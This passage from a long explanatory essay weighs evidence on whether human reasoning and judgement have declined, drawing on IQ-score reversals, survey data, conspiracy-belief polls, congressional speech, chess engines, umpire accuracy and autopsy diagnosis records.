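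Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, describe the usual procedure. Analysts fit a statistical model to the results from both years and add requirements one at a time:

1. The same questions group together in both years.
2. Each question is as closely tied to ability in one year as in the other.
3. People of equal ability get the same score on each question, on average.
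4. The remaining random variation is the same size.

If a requirement makes the model fit the data clearly worse, the test is not invariant. "Wireless" would fail at the third step. Older tests often fail at least one step. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five tests and found that invariance between generations did not hold. That casts doubt on the size of the earlier rise in scores, as well as on the fall.

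### The Norwegian scores re-examined

The Norwegian army's test has three parts: completing patterns of shapes, matching words of similar meaning, and arithmetic. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mostly from the patterns and the later fall mostly from words and arithmetic. They conclude that the fall reflects those specific abilities and not general ability. They are a little more cautious about the rise, writing that the gains "do not uniformly translate" into higher general ability. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, reports that conscripts of equal general ability got different scores depending on the year.

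A summary of the paper *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* on a test company's forum says scores probably fell because some of the words in the test have become outdated and Norwegian schools have moved from calculation by hand towards mathematical concepts. Arithmetic scores are now lower than in 1957, but pattern scores have stayed about level since the 1990s.

The main published response is *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026), a review of the region's military tests. Wahlkrantz and Melin accept that the meaning of Norwegian test scores may have changed, but point out that this does not rule out a real decline in ability. Nordmo and colleagues also allow that changes in both ability and the test may have contributed to the lower scores. The review shows that the test changed more than people often assume.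 The army modernised the arithmetic questions in the mid-1960s and made them multiple choice in the 1990s. Multiple choice allows guessing, which should have raised scores, so that change is unlikely to have caused the fall.

Both Norwegian studies can be right. Younger brothers did worse than older ones on the same test because they knew fewer old-fashioned words and had practised less arithmetic. Not knowing an obsolete word doesn't worsen anyone's judgement, but someone who is weak at arithmetic may be less likely to notice that a discount is false or a risk exaggerated, even with a calculator. Although Nordmo and colleagues' finding counts against a general decline in Norwegians' mental ability, it does not show that they calculate as well as they used to.

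### Germany, Austria and older Europeans

The best evidence for a real fall in ability comes from Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 19,474 pupils aged about 15 who took a test of reasoning with shapes in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Each of its 16 questions showed three figures in a sequence, and pupils worked out the rule and chose the next two. The questions used no arithmetic and no words that could go out of date. The test met even the strictest requirement for invariance, and scores fell by about five IQ points in ten years.

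However, the pupils of 2012 took the test on paper and the later ones took it on computers. Scores had already fallen by nearly four of the five points by 2018. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out an effect of the format. But if the screen made every question harder by a similar amount, it would look just like a loss of ability. Scores in the Danish army's test dropped by one point when it switched to computers. If the German switch lowered scores by about the same amount, about four points of real decline would remain. Pupils also took this test as part of PISA, so some of the decline may be due to less effort. Between 2018 and 2022, when pupils used computers both times, scores fell by about one point.

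In Austria, by contrast, Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 people aged 14 to 85 and found gains in every area tested between 2005 and 2018, from about 3 points to about 14. A gain of 14 points in 13 years is several times the usual Flynn effect, which suggests that the samples differed. The 2005 group did not match the population in age and sex, and the researchers lacked the question-by-question results needed to check whether the test measured the same abilities in that group as in the later ones. The 2011 and 2018 groups passed both checks. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* also found gains on most tests among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, but a change in whom the air force selected could easily have produced them.

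One explanation for such mixed results is that people have become more specialised. A decathlete who trains only for the javelin will throw further but may get a lower total score, without having become less of an athlete. If the same has happened to mental abilities, people's scores on different kinds of test should now be less closely correlated. In the Austrian samples the correlation did weaken slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and among the pilots it did not change.

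Older Europeans' test scores have risen too. The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe gives short mental tests to people aged 50 and over. Between 2005 and 2022, across 22 countries, the number of words that new participants could recall from a list of ten rose from 4.8 to 5.5, and the number of animals they could name in a minute rose from 18.6 to 22.3. On the IQ scale, the gains range from about one point a decade in arithmetic to four in naming animals. The gains are smaller after adjusting for age and schooling, and the gain in arithmetic becomes a very slight loss. Most of these short tests cannot be checked for invariance.

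These gains are consistent with the falls among young men. The typical participant in 2005 was born around 1941, and the typical new participant in 2022 around 1959. Danish scores rose fastest across the generations born between those years. So young adults can score lower than their parents did at the same age while pensioners score higher than earlier pensioners did, and the average across all adults may still be rising.

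### From intelligence to judgement

Even a real fall in intelligence would affect some kinds of judgement much more than others. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, compared university students with higher and lower scores on college entrance tests. The higher scorers were no less prone to many well-known errors, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate, sticking with a plan because of money already spent, or favouring evidence for their own side. They did better on some other problems, including those that required setting aside their beliefs to judge whether an argument was logical.

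The recorded falls in IQ scores would probably have only a small effect on the errors that are linked to intelligence. A drop of three IQ points, about the size of Norway's, is a fifth of a standard deviation. Stanovich gives a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and resisting the easy answer, so the tendency to resist it would fall by about 0.06 standard deviations. The average person would then rank about 48th from the bottom among 100 people from before the fall, rather than in the middle. Like the estimate from reading scores, this assumes that a correlation across individuals also holds for changes over time.

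In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff compared people's intelligence test scores with their results on the Adult Decision-Making Competence scale, a set of tasks based on everyday decisions. People with higher intelligence scores tended to do better on the decision tasks. But people who did better on those tasks also tended to have fewer mishaps, even after the researchers allowed for intelligence and social background. IQ tests therefore don't measure everything that protects people from bad decisions, and the part they leave out could improve or decline without changing IQ scores.

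## Reported difficulty, false beliefs and the impression of decline

Since 2013, a yearly telephone survey of American adults has asked whether, because of a physical, mental or emotional condition, they have "serious difficulty concentrating, remembering, or making decisions". More people now answer yes. Unlike PISA or an IQ test, the survey asks directly about making decisions.

Ka-Ho Wong, Adam de Havenon and their co-authors analysed over 4.5 million survey responses and found that the share of US adults reporting difficulty with memory or thinking rose from 5.3 per cent in 2013 to 7.4 per cent in 2023 (American Academy of Neurology, *Sharp rise in memory and thinking problems among US adults, study finds*, 2025). The share nearly doubled among adults under 40, from 5.1 to 9.7 per cent, but fell slightly among people aged 70 and over, from 7.3 to 6.6 per cent.

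The rate rose by 3.8 percentage points in households with incomes under $35,000 and by 2.1 points in those above $75,000, which supports De Havenon's statement that the steepest increases were among people who were already disadvantaged. But the proportional increase was larger in the richer group, whose rate more than doubled from 1.8 per cent, while the poorer group's grew by less than half.

The researchers left out everybody who had ever been told they had depression, because depression impairs memory and concentration, and left out 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the survey. De Havenon, Wong and colleagues (2026) added the results for 2024 and tried different exclusions in a follow-up on adults under 40, *Factors Associated With the Rising Trend in Self‐Reported Cognitive Disability*.

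| Adults under 40 reporting serious difficulty | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| Without a history of depression | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| Without a history of depression or any day of poor mental health in the past month | 2.8% | 5.2% |

The exclusions greatly change the level of reported difficulty but have little effect on the trend. Depression explains part of the rise in the top row. The share of under-40s with a history of depression rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, and the published figures imply that about 35 per cent of that group reported difficulty in 2013, against 5 per cent of other under-40s. Multiplying the increase in share by the gap between those two rates gives about 2.6 points of the 7.8-point rise. The rest comes from higher rates of reported difficulty within both groups.

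### What a yes can mean

A person may report difficulty concentrating because their concentration has got worse, or because they now see the same level of concentration as a problem. In *Having Trouble Concentrating or Remembering?*, Wong told University of Utah Health that lower stigma may explain some of the increase but probably not all of it, and also mentioned economic stress. The rise was already visible in 2016, so the pandemic cannot have started it.

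Some of the follow-up's results suggest that people have become more willing to report difficulty. Among the under-40s who report it, the share with a job rose from 56 to 65 per cent, and the share with a degree also rose. Both changes would happen if people with milder problems had started to answer yes. De Havenon and colleagues reply that young adults are not simply reporting more of every disability, because reported difficulty with walking fell over the same years. But people could have become more willing to report mental difficulties without becoming more willing to report physical ones.

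The survey also cannot show whether anything changed around 2012, when the decline Burn-Murdoch describes begins, because its organisers added the question only in 2013 (Courtney-Long, Carroll and colleagues, 2015, *Prevalence of Disability and Disability Type Among Adults*). Among older people, reported problems predict further decline, but nobody knows whether that holds for the young, according to Science News' *More young U.S. adults report trouble with memory and focus*.

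The answers have a more basic weakness as evidence about judgement, because people can report difficulty with decisions they make well and no difficulty with decisions they make badly.

### Attention as tests measure it

Psychologists have measured attention in much the same way for decades with the d2 test, which dates from 1962. It consists of lines of the letters d and p with small dashes above and below them. People have 20 seconds per line to cross out every d with exactly two dashes. Their concentration score is the number of letters they cross out correctly minus the number they cross out wrongly.

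*Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) pooled results from 21,291 people in 287 groups who took the test between 1990 and 2021. Adults' concentration scores rose slightly, and children's did not clearly change. Children did make more errors over time, which would fit the growing share of hasty readers in PISA.

Neither the adults' gain nor the increase in children's errors is certain. Both disappear when the analysis covers only German-speaking countries, and the adults' gain also disappears under a statistical method that gives unusual samples less weight. It is safer to conclude only that the researchers found no fall in concentration scores.

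This contradicts the telephone survey less directly than it seems to, because only 19 of the 287 groups were American and an average can hide a decline in a minority. If an extra five people in every 100 lost one standard deviation of concentration, the average would drop by only 0.05 standard deviations, which would probably be too small to detect in a collection of small and varied samples.

The test also takes only about ten minutes and is supervised, so it measures whether people can concentrate when asked to, not whether they do so at home with a phone beside them. Steady scores are consistent with Burn-Murdoch's view that people's capacity is intact but they use it less, and also with no change at all.

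### Conspiracy theories

If people had become worse at weighing evidence, more of them might believe things that are probably false. In polls cited in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022), 59 per cent of Americans said that people are more likely to believe conspiracy theories than they were 25 years ago.

Uscinski and colleagues found 37 questions about conspiracy theories in national polls from 1966 onwards and asked them again in the same words, mostly in 2021. Belief rose significantly for six of the theories, fell for 15 and showed no significant change for 16. On average, belief fell by almost four percentage points.

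| Belief | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was responsible for President Kennedy's assassination | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
| Somebody is hiding human contact with aliens | 23% (2019) | 33% (2020) |
| US officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19% (2011) | 19% (2021) |
| The police conspired to frame O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% (2021) |
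| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) |

Conspiracy beliefs about Covid-19 did not spread much either, though many journalists said at the time that they were spreading fast. The share of Americans who thought that powerful people had released the virus on purpose was 31 per cent in March 2020 and 29 per cent in May 2021. In six European countries, belief in conspiracy theories rose significantly in only one of 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018.

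The choice of questions may have biased the result towards a decline. Pollsters ask about a theory when it is in the news, and belief may then fade with public interest. They asked about Simpson, for example, in the month his murder trial ended. If new theories replaced the old ones, a study that followed only the old ones would still record a decline. Uscinski and colleagues checked this and found that theories first polled more recently tended to start with fewer believers, but that may only mean that pollsters now ask about more obscure theories.

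Uscinski and colleagues' better measure is agreement with general statements, such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places". These name no particular event, so they cannot go out of date as questions about specific events can. Agreement rose a little between 2012 and 2016, then went back to its 2012 level or below. However, this series covers only nine years and begins when social media were already widespread. The researchers also concede that suspicious people may have become less willing to answer polls, which would hide an increase.

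What people believe depends on what they have heard as well as how well they weigh it, so steady levels of belief in conspiracy theories are only indirect evidence that judgement has not got worse. But they are evidence against the common claim that the internet has made the public much more gullible.

### Speeches in Congress

Politicians may dispute climate science more often than they used to, even if the public does not. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* that speeches in the US Congress disputing mainstream climate science became more common between 1994 and 2023. Yet the share of Americans who told pollsters that global warming is a hoax fell from 37 per cent in 2013 to 19 per cent in 2021.

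Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, studied the style of political argument in about 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They used a list of 49 words that suggest an appeal to evidence, such as "fact" and "proof", and another of 35 that suggest intuition, such as "guess" and "believe". A program gave each word a set of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so that words with similar uses got similar numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for each list and each passage, then scored each passage by its similarity to the evidence list minus its similarity to the intuition list.

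The score peaked in 1975–76 and has since fallen to its lowest level on record. Both parties' scores fell, although the Republicans' dropped more sharply in 2021–22. The trend looks much the same when every topic gets equal weight and when the program learns word meanings separately for each period.

To test the score, the researchers asked people to rate 592 passages. When raters considered one passage evidence-based and another intuitive, the score put the two in the right order 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was more accurate than that for speeches from the 1960s to the 1990s, but little better than guessing for some earlier decades. The fall since the 1970s is therefore more reliable than the ups and downs before 1930.

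But the score measures the words politicians use, and they can use the word "fact" when saying something false. Examples in Aroyehun and colleagues' 2024 draft show that the score is only loosely related to reasoning. A senator's question about what form a table will take counts as evidence-based, and a tribute to a dead colleague counts as intuitive. The list of intuition words also includes "lie", "dishonest", "propaganda" and "fake news". If members of Congress start accusing one another of lying more often, the score can fall even if they weigh evidence as carefully as before. The score does tend to be lower when the parties vote further apart.

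Members of Congress also have new reasons to perform. Television cameras arrived in the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, and party leaders influence who gets to speak. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that populist audiences judge a speaker's honesty more by sincerity than by accuracy. Members' tweets show a different pattern from their speeches. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* used a similar word count and found that appeals to evidence and appeals to belief both became more common in tweets, especially from late 2016.

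The timing also doesn't fit a general decline in ability, because congressional language began to change in the mid-1970s, when intelligence scores were still rising in most places. Word counts can show that political speech has changed, but finding out whether politicians make worse decisions would require examining those decisions.

### Why decline seems obvious

More than 2,000 years ago, the Roman historian Livy complained that his fellow citizens' morals had collapsed. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) argue that people would think morals had declined whether or not they had.

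"The illusion of moral decline" (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) analysed 177 questions from American surveys between 1949 and 2019 about whether people had become less honest, kind or moral. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said things had got worse, and they were as likely to say so in the early surveys as in the late ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. Yet when pollsters asked about current behaviour, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, the answers barely changed between 1965 and 2020.

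The surveys could have missed a modest decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert report that the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers, on average. But people's answers differ so much in any one year that even a real trend would explain little of the variation. If the share answering yes to a question fell evenly from 50 to 40 per cent, the year would explain only about 0.3 per cent. The surveys should still have detected a decline as steep as the one people described, which was half a point on a seven-point scale between 2005 and 2020.

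Experiments can test for decline without relying on opinion. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or be selfish. Each earns more by being selfish whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* reports that researchers who combined 511 experiments on such games expected to find that cooperation had fallen. Mastroianni told Nautilus that it had instead risen by 10 percentage points since 1956. Most members of the public whom Mastroianni and Gilbert asked also guessed that cooperation had fallen.

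"The illusion of moral decline" explains the impression by combining two known habits of mind. People notice and hear more bad news than good about strangers, and bad memories fade faster than good ones. Suppose somebody hears of 60 bad acts and 40 good ones in one year. Ten years later they have forgotten half of the bad acts but only a fifth of the good ones, so they remember 30 bad and 32 good. If they still hear of 60 bad acts and 40 good ones each year, the past seems better than the present although nothing has changed.

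If this is right, the impression should weaken for times that people cannot remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 387 Americans to rate how kind, honest, nice and good people were at various dates. The average rating was 4.27 out of 7 for the present, 4.96 for the time when the participants were 20, 5.13 for the year they were born and 5.14 for 20 years before their birth. People of all ages thought that the decline had begun around the time they were born.

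Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) repeated this experiment with 533 people and found the same pattern. That confirms what people believe but not Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation for it, which they call only a candidate. The replication also did not retest their claim that everyday morality has held steady.

Their study concerns kindness and honesty, and nobody has shown that the same illusion affects views about other people's judgement. It plausibly does, since foolish decisions make news and sensible ones rarely do. That is a reason to give little weight to executives and commentators who say that people used to think more clearly. The illusion doesn't undermine the evidence of falling test scores, because the 2012 scores are based on pupils' written answers, not on anyone's memory of how well they read.

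## Decisions that can be checked against a right answer

In a few occupations, such as chess, baseball umpiring and hospital medicine, people have made the same kind of decision for decades, and researchers can now check records of those decisions against a right answer. Most of the records show improvement. These are real decisions, so they are closer to judgement than a school test is, but they come from small groups of experts.

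### Chess moves since 1890

Chess players can see the whole position, but nobody can work out every line of play that might follow, so they have to judge which move is best. Chess programs are now far stronger than any person and can supply something close to a right answer. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, used one to grade 1.6 million moves from professional games played between 1890 and 2014. The players were 20 world champions and 4,274 of their opponents.

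The engine picked the best move in each position, and the researchers counted how often the player had picked the same one. A player who matched the engine on 24 moves out of 40 would score 60 per cent. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) explains that the count excludes the standard opening and closing moves that players know by heart. The researchers used the same engine for every game, so the same move in the same position gets the same score whether it was played in 1900 or 2010.

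Chess players born after the 1970s scored about 8 per cent higher than those born around the 1870s, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves* (2020). Players of every generation improved quickly until their early twenties, peaked at about 35 and declined after 45. American borrowers paid the least for credit at around 53, so different kinds of judgement seem to peak at different ages.

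Later generations also played well at a younger age. Strittmatter and colleagues found that this was a cohort effect, not a period effect, and suggest that later-born players had more experience. The rise was steepest in the 1990s, when strong chess engines became available on home computers and teenagers could practise against them.

One weakness of the data is that players retire from tournaments when they can no longer compete. In LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020), Uwe Sunde says this probably makes the decline after 50 look gentler than it is. These retirements don't explain why 30-year-olds play better than 30-year-olds did a century ago.

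Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, found a slower rise. They graded 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by each year's 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under the age of 20, the 20 best over 65, and the opponents of all three groups. Between 1995 and 2010 the top 20 increased their share of best moves by only about 2 per cent, against more than 8 per cent in Strittmatter and colleagues' study. Only the young players improved suddenly, around 1999. The choice of players may explain the difference. An average based on world champions and their opponents will rise if later champions face stronger opponents, even if the best players of each year haven't improved as much.

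Bilalić and colleagues also looked at how bad the wrong moves were. Engines measure this in hundredths of a pawn, but losing the equivalent of two pawns is disastrous in an even game and hardly matters in one that is already won. So the researchers also estimated how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, and the top players improved by that measure too.

Their data also contain the only hint of a decline in chess. The top players stopped improving in the early 2010s, when Burn-Murdoch thinks reasoning peaked, and both they and the juniors played worse in 2020 and 2021. A statistical test for sudden changes did not detect the drop. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that players may have had less time to think, because faster games had become common, and that playing from home during the pandemic may have hurt their play. Players over 65 were improving in the same years, although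 the data on them are more limited.

Engines probably caused some of the earlier gains. The accuracy of the top 20 tracked the strength of the best available engine with a correlation of 0.75, but any two things that rise over 37 years will tend to correlate. A comparison from the 1980s is more convincing. West German players had chess computers to practise with and Soviet players did not, and the West Germans improved more. (Players of the board game Go also improved after a strong engine became free to use in 2017.)

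### Balls and strikes

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire has to call it at once as a strike if it crossed the strike zone or a ball if it missed. The zone is an invisible box over home plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to the middle of the chest. Since 2008, tracking systems have recorded where pitches in the American major leagues crossed the plate.

Baseball umpires made the right call 84.1 per cent of the time in 2008, according to *Strike Zone Update Part 2* on the statistics site FanGraphs. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports a record 92.83 per cent in 2025, which means the share of wrong calls more than halved. Accuracy set a new record every year except 2024, when it slipped from 92.81 to 92.53 per cent. Umpires improved even though pitches became harder to judge and catchers got better at making near misses look like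 strikes.

*On the evolution of the accuracy, within-game consistency, and geometry of the strike zone* (Post, Tang and Zimmerman, 2025) measured umpires' accuracy slightly differently and found that it rose from just under 86 per cent in 2008 to almost 92 per cent in 2023. Umpires also became more consistent within a game, which means less noise. Some bias remained, since the zone they enforced in 2023 was still about 10 per cent too large.

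Much of the improvement came from measurement. Mills recounts in *Umpire Analytics* (2017) that the league asked team officials to chart pitches by hand in the 1990s. In 2001 it put cameras in a few ballparks, and umpires began to receive a CD-ROM of their calls, though the umpire Jerry Crawford admitted throwing his discs away. From 2009 umpires could read a detailed report online after every game. In a separate paper, *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation* (2017), Mills found that accuracy improved when the league introduced better monitoring and again when it improved training and feedback. Younger umpires gained more from the feedback.

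Some of the rise came from a change in who the umpires were. Young umpires promoted for scoring well on the tracking system replaced older ones who had not been promoted that way, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 1*. In a Boston University analysis of calls up to 2018, the ten most accurate umpires averaged 2.7 years of experience and the ten least accurate averaged 20.6. But practice also seems to help. Since 2017, umpires have been 0.19 percentage points less accurate in the first months of a season than over the full season, according to FanGraphs' *Umpiring Is About To Get Better*. The difference is small, but a change of personnel is unlikely to explain it, since most of the same people work all season.

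The record of 2025 is less impressive than it looks, because the overall score rose partly as a result of umpires calling more balls. About 68 per cent of the pitches they ruled on that year were outside the zone, so an umpire who called every pitch a ball would have been right 68 per cent of the time. Umpires shifted towards calling balls after the league narrowed, before the season, the margin within which it forgives a wrong call. They became more accurate on pitches outside the zone, but their accuracy on pitches inside it fell by 1.7 percentage points.

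The same trick cannot explain the gains since 2008, because umpires' accuracy rose both on pitches inside the zone, by 13 percentage points, and on those outside it, by 7 points. Umpires have also nearly stopped making obvious mistakes. About two thirds of their wrong calls in 2008 were on pitches near the edge of the zone, and by 2022 the share was 96 per cent, according to FanGraphs' *We May Never Find Out How Good Umpires Can Be*.

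### Diagnoses checked at autopsy

Calling a pitch depends largely on eyesight. Diagnosis is closer to what most people mean by judgement, because a doctor has to choose a treatment before knowing all the facts. When a patient dies, a pathologist can examine the body and compare the cause of death with the doctor's diagnosis.

Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues (2012), in *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, did this for 1,800 adults who had died in and around Berlin, chosen at random from the autopsies of 1988, 1993, 1998, 2003 and 2008. They focused mainly on "class I" discrepancies, where the doctor had missed a condition that contributed to the death and the right treatment might have prolonged the patient's life.

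| Most serious discrepancy found | 1988 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I (treatment might have prolonged life) | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Any major discrepancy, including class I | 43.4% | 27.1% |
| Minor discrepancy only | 16.4% | 33.0% |

The share of patients with any discrepancy stayed at about 60 per cent, but far fewer of the discrepancies were major. Minor ones rose partly because the researchers classified each patient by the worst discrepancy. A patient whose doctors missed both a heart attack and a harmless cyst counted as a major case, but if doctors now catch the heart attack and miss only the cyst, the patient counts as a minor case. Pathologists may also have begun to record minor findings more carefully.

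Autopsy figures can mislead because doctors and families choose which bodies to examine. Suppose that 1,000 patients die in a hospital, 800 after a clear illness and 200 after a puzzling one. The doctors are wrong about 5 per cent of the clear cases and 30 per cent of the puzzling ones, so they make 40 plus 60, or 100, errors. If the hospital examines all 1,000 bodies, it will find an error rate of 10 per cent. If it examines only 100 clear cases and 100 puzzling ones, it can expect to find 5 plus 30 errors in 200 bodies, a rate of 17.5 per cent, even though the doctors made the same number of mistakes. The figures can also be too low if doctors who fear lawsuits avoid an autopsy when they suspect that they made a mistake.

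A similar effect appeared in baseball in 2026. A machine overturned 54 per cent of the calls that players chose to challenge (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*), although umpires had got only about 7 per cent of all calls wrong the year before.

In 1988 Berlin's university hospitals autopsied 97 per cent of deaths in the east of the city and 45 per cent in the west. By 2008 they autopsied 20 per cent. If doctors increasingly asked for autopsies only in puzzling cases, the error rate should have risen. It fell by more than half, so the true improvement may be larger than the measured one. But Wittschieber and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the two halves of the city in 1988, even though one autopsied twice as large a share of deaths. That suggests selection mattered little, though with 300 cases on each side the comparison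 could easily have missed a gap of five or six percentage points.

A much larger body of evidence points the same way. Van den Tweel and Wittekind (2015), in *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*, summarise a 2003 review by Shojania and colleagues, which combined 53 autopsy series from studies published between 1966 and 2002. Error rates fell over time, even after the reviewers adjusted for the share of deaths that each hospital examined. They estimated that an American hospital of the time would find major errors in 8.4 per cent of its autopsies and class I errors in 4.1 per cent if it examined every death. If it examined only about 5 per cent of deaths, the rates would be 24.4 and 6.7 per cent. At a hospital that examines few deaths, most of the apparent rate of major errors could therefore come from how it chooses bodies for autopsy. Van den Tweel and Wittekind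 also mention a series of 591 patients in India between 1947 and 2010, in which discrepancies fell significantly, to 9.3 per cent by the end.

The record from Hangzhou, China, shows the opposite. In *An Analysis of 60 Years of Autopsy Data from Zhejiang University*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2014) counted a diagnosis as right if any of the doctor's first three suggestions matched the pathologist's findings.

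| Decade | Autopsies | Share of adults | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 873 | 34% | 34% |
| 1960s | 1,037 | 34% | 37% |
| 1970s | 595 | 40% | 43% |
| 1980s | 555 | 21% | 31% |
| 1990s | 102 | 36% | 41% |
| 2000s | 978 | 77% | 74% |

The apparent sharp decline in Chinese doctors' accuracy after 2000 may reflect a change in who was autopsied. In the 1980s half were newborn babies or fetuses, and in the 2000s more than three quarters were adults. From the 1960s on, the share of wrong diagnoses rose and fell with the share of adults. Zhu and colleagues add that most of the autopsies in the last decade followed both a dispute between relatives and medical staff and an unclear diagnosis before death. Many patients had died suddenly, before doctors could examine them properly.

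A change in the mix of diseases cannot be the main explanation, because the share of wrong diagnoses rose from 17 per cent in the 1980s to 86 per cent in the 2000s among deaths from respiratory disease alone. It is hard to believe that doctors became five times as likely to misdiagnose the same diseases while their equipment was improving. Disputes are a much more plausible explanation, since families rarely start one when the diagnosis looks right. The Hangzhou series is therefore weak evidence of decline, and the 2003 review deserves the most weight among the medical records.

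### Better tools or better judgement

Chess players may train with an engine but cannot consult one during a tournament game, and until 2026 major-league umpires called every pitch without a machine's help. Their scores therefore measure their own judgement, even though machines helped to train it.

Doctors' scores depend on their equipment as well as their judgement. A physician in 2008 had better scans and laboratory tests than one in 1988, and might have reached the right diagnosis more often without reasoning any better. Wittschieber and colleagues credit the improvement to better diagnostic tools as well as to better knowledge and clinical management. They avoid the phrase "diagnostic error" because a doctor can reason well and still be misled by an unclear scan. A fairer test of judgement would give today's doctors only the case notes from 1988 and compare their diagnoses with the originals.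 Even then, today's doctors might do better because they know more medicine, not because their judgement has improved.

Doctors have probably learned little from autopsy feedback. Van den Tweel and Wittekind know of no study showing that autopsies improve the care of later patients, and they report that the results mostly go unread in hospital records. Unlike umpires, who get a report on every game, doctors may never learn that a patient died of something other than what they diagnosed. The medical gains therefore more likely came from better equipment and knowledge.

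Weather forecasts are much more accurate than when Brier devised his score for the US Weather Bureau, but forecasters have since acquired satellites and computer models of the atmosphere. Better scores for the published forecasts are therefore evidence that the whole system has improved. To isolate the forecaster's contribution, a researcher would also have to score the computer's raw forecast and see how much the person improved on it each year. Economic forecasts are harder still to compare over time because some years are harder to predict than others, so a run of small errors may only mean that the economy was calm.

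### What experts' records leave out

Experts can improve while everybody else gets worse. The best players in a sport will be better if they are drawn from ten million people instead of one million, even if the average player is no better. Baseball leagues promote the umpires who score well and can stop using those who don't, but there is no such selection among people who take out mortgages or vote.

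Experts also get unusually good feedback. A chess player knows who won by the end of the day and can use an engine to find out which move was the mistake. Somebody who picks the wrong pension may not find out for 30 years, if ever, because nobody can see what the other pension would have paid them. The umpires show that people can keep improving at a judgement when somebody measures each decision and tells them the result, but not that people improve, or even hold steady, without that feedback.

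These series are still evidence against a general collapse in people's capacity to judge, because umpires would then be unlikely to set a new record nearly every year. But better training could hide a modest loss. If umpires had become slightly less able to concentrate since 2012, and better training had more than made up for it, their scores would look the same.

There are no comparable long-term records for most of the judgements that worry people. Nobody has used a consistent method over decades to score how well ordinary people choose a pension, decide whether a symptom needs a doctor, work out which news to believe, or pick the candidate who would best serve their aims. Voting may not even have a right answer to score against, since people want different things.

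Financial choices would be the easiest place to start, because some have a plainly cheaper option, as did the credit-card offer that Agarwal and colleagues studied. A bank could directly measure whether this one everyday judgement was getting worse by repeating the same offer to similar customers every ten years and recording how many chose the cheaper option.

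## Where machines judge better than people, and where they do not

In chess and baseball umpiring, a machine can calculate or measure the right answer. Comparing people with machines is harder when both have to predict what will happen from the same incomplete facts. Psychologists have been making that comparison for about 70 years.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining the facts about a case. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines both. In the clinical method, a person considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a view. In the mechanical or statistical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. "Clinical" judgement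 in this sense includes a parole board's as well as a doctor's.

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with experts, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education and other fields, and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest the two were about equal. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl went further and put the share of studies that favoured the expert at "not more than 5 percent".

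Compared with the formulas, more experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones, and experts did worse when they had interview notes. But these results are averages over many fields, and there are exceptions, such as medical diagnosis. Doctors have short scoring rules for diagnosing particular diseases, and in the few direct comparisons these rules have rarely done better than the doctors' own judgement. A rule that correctly clears more healthy patients also tends to miss more sick ones.

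### Why simple formulas do well

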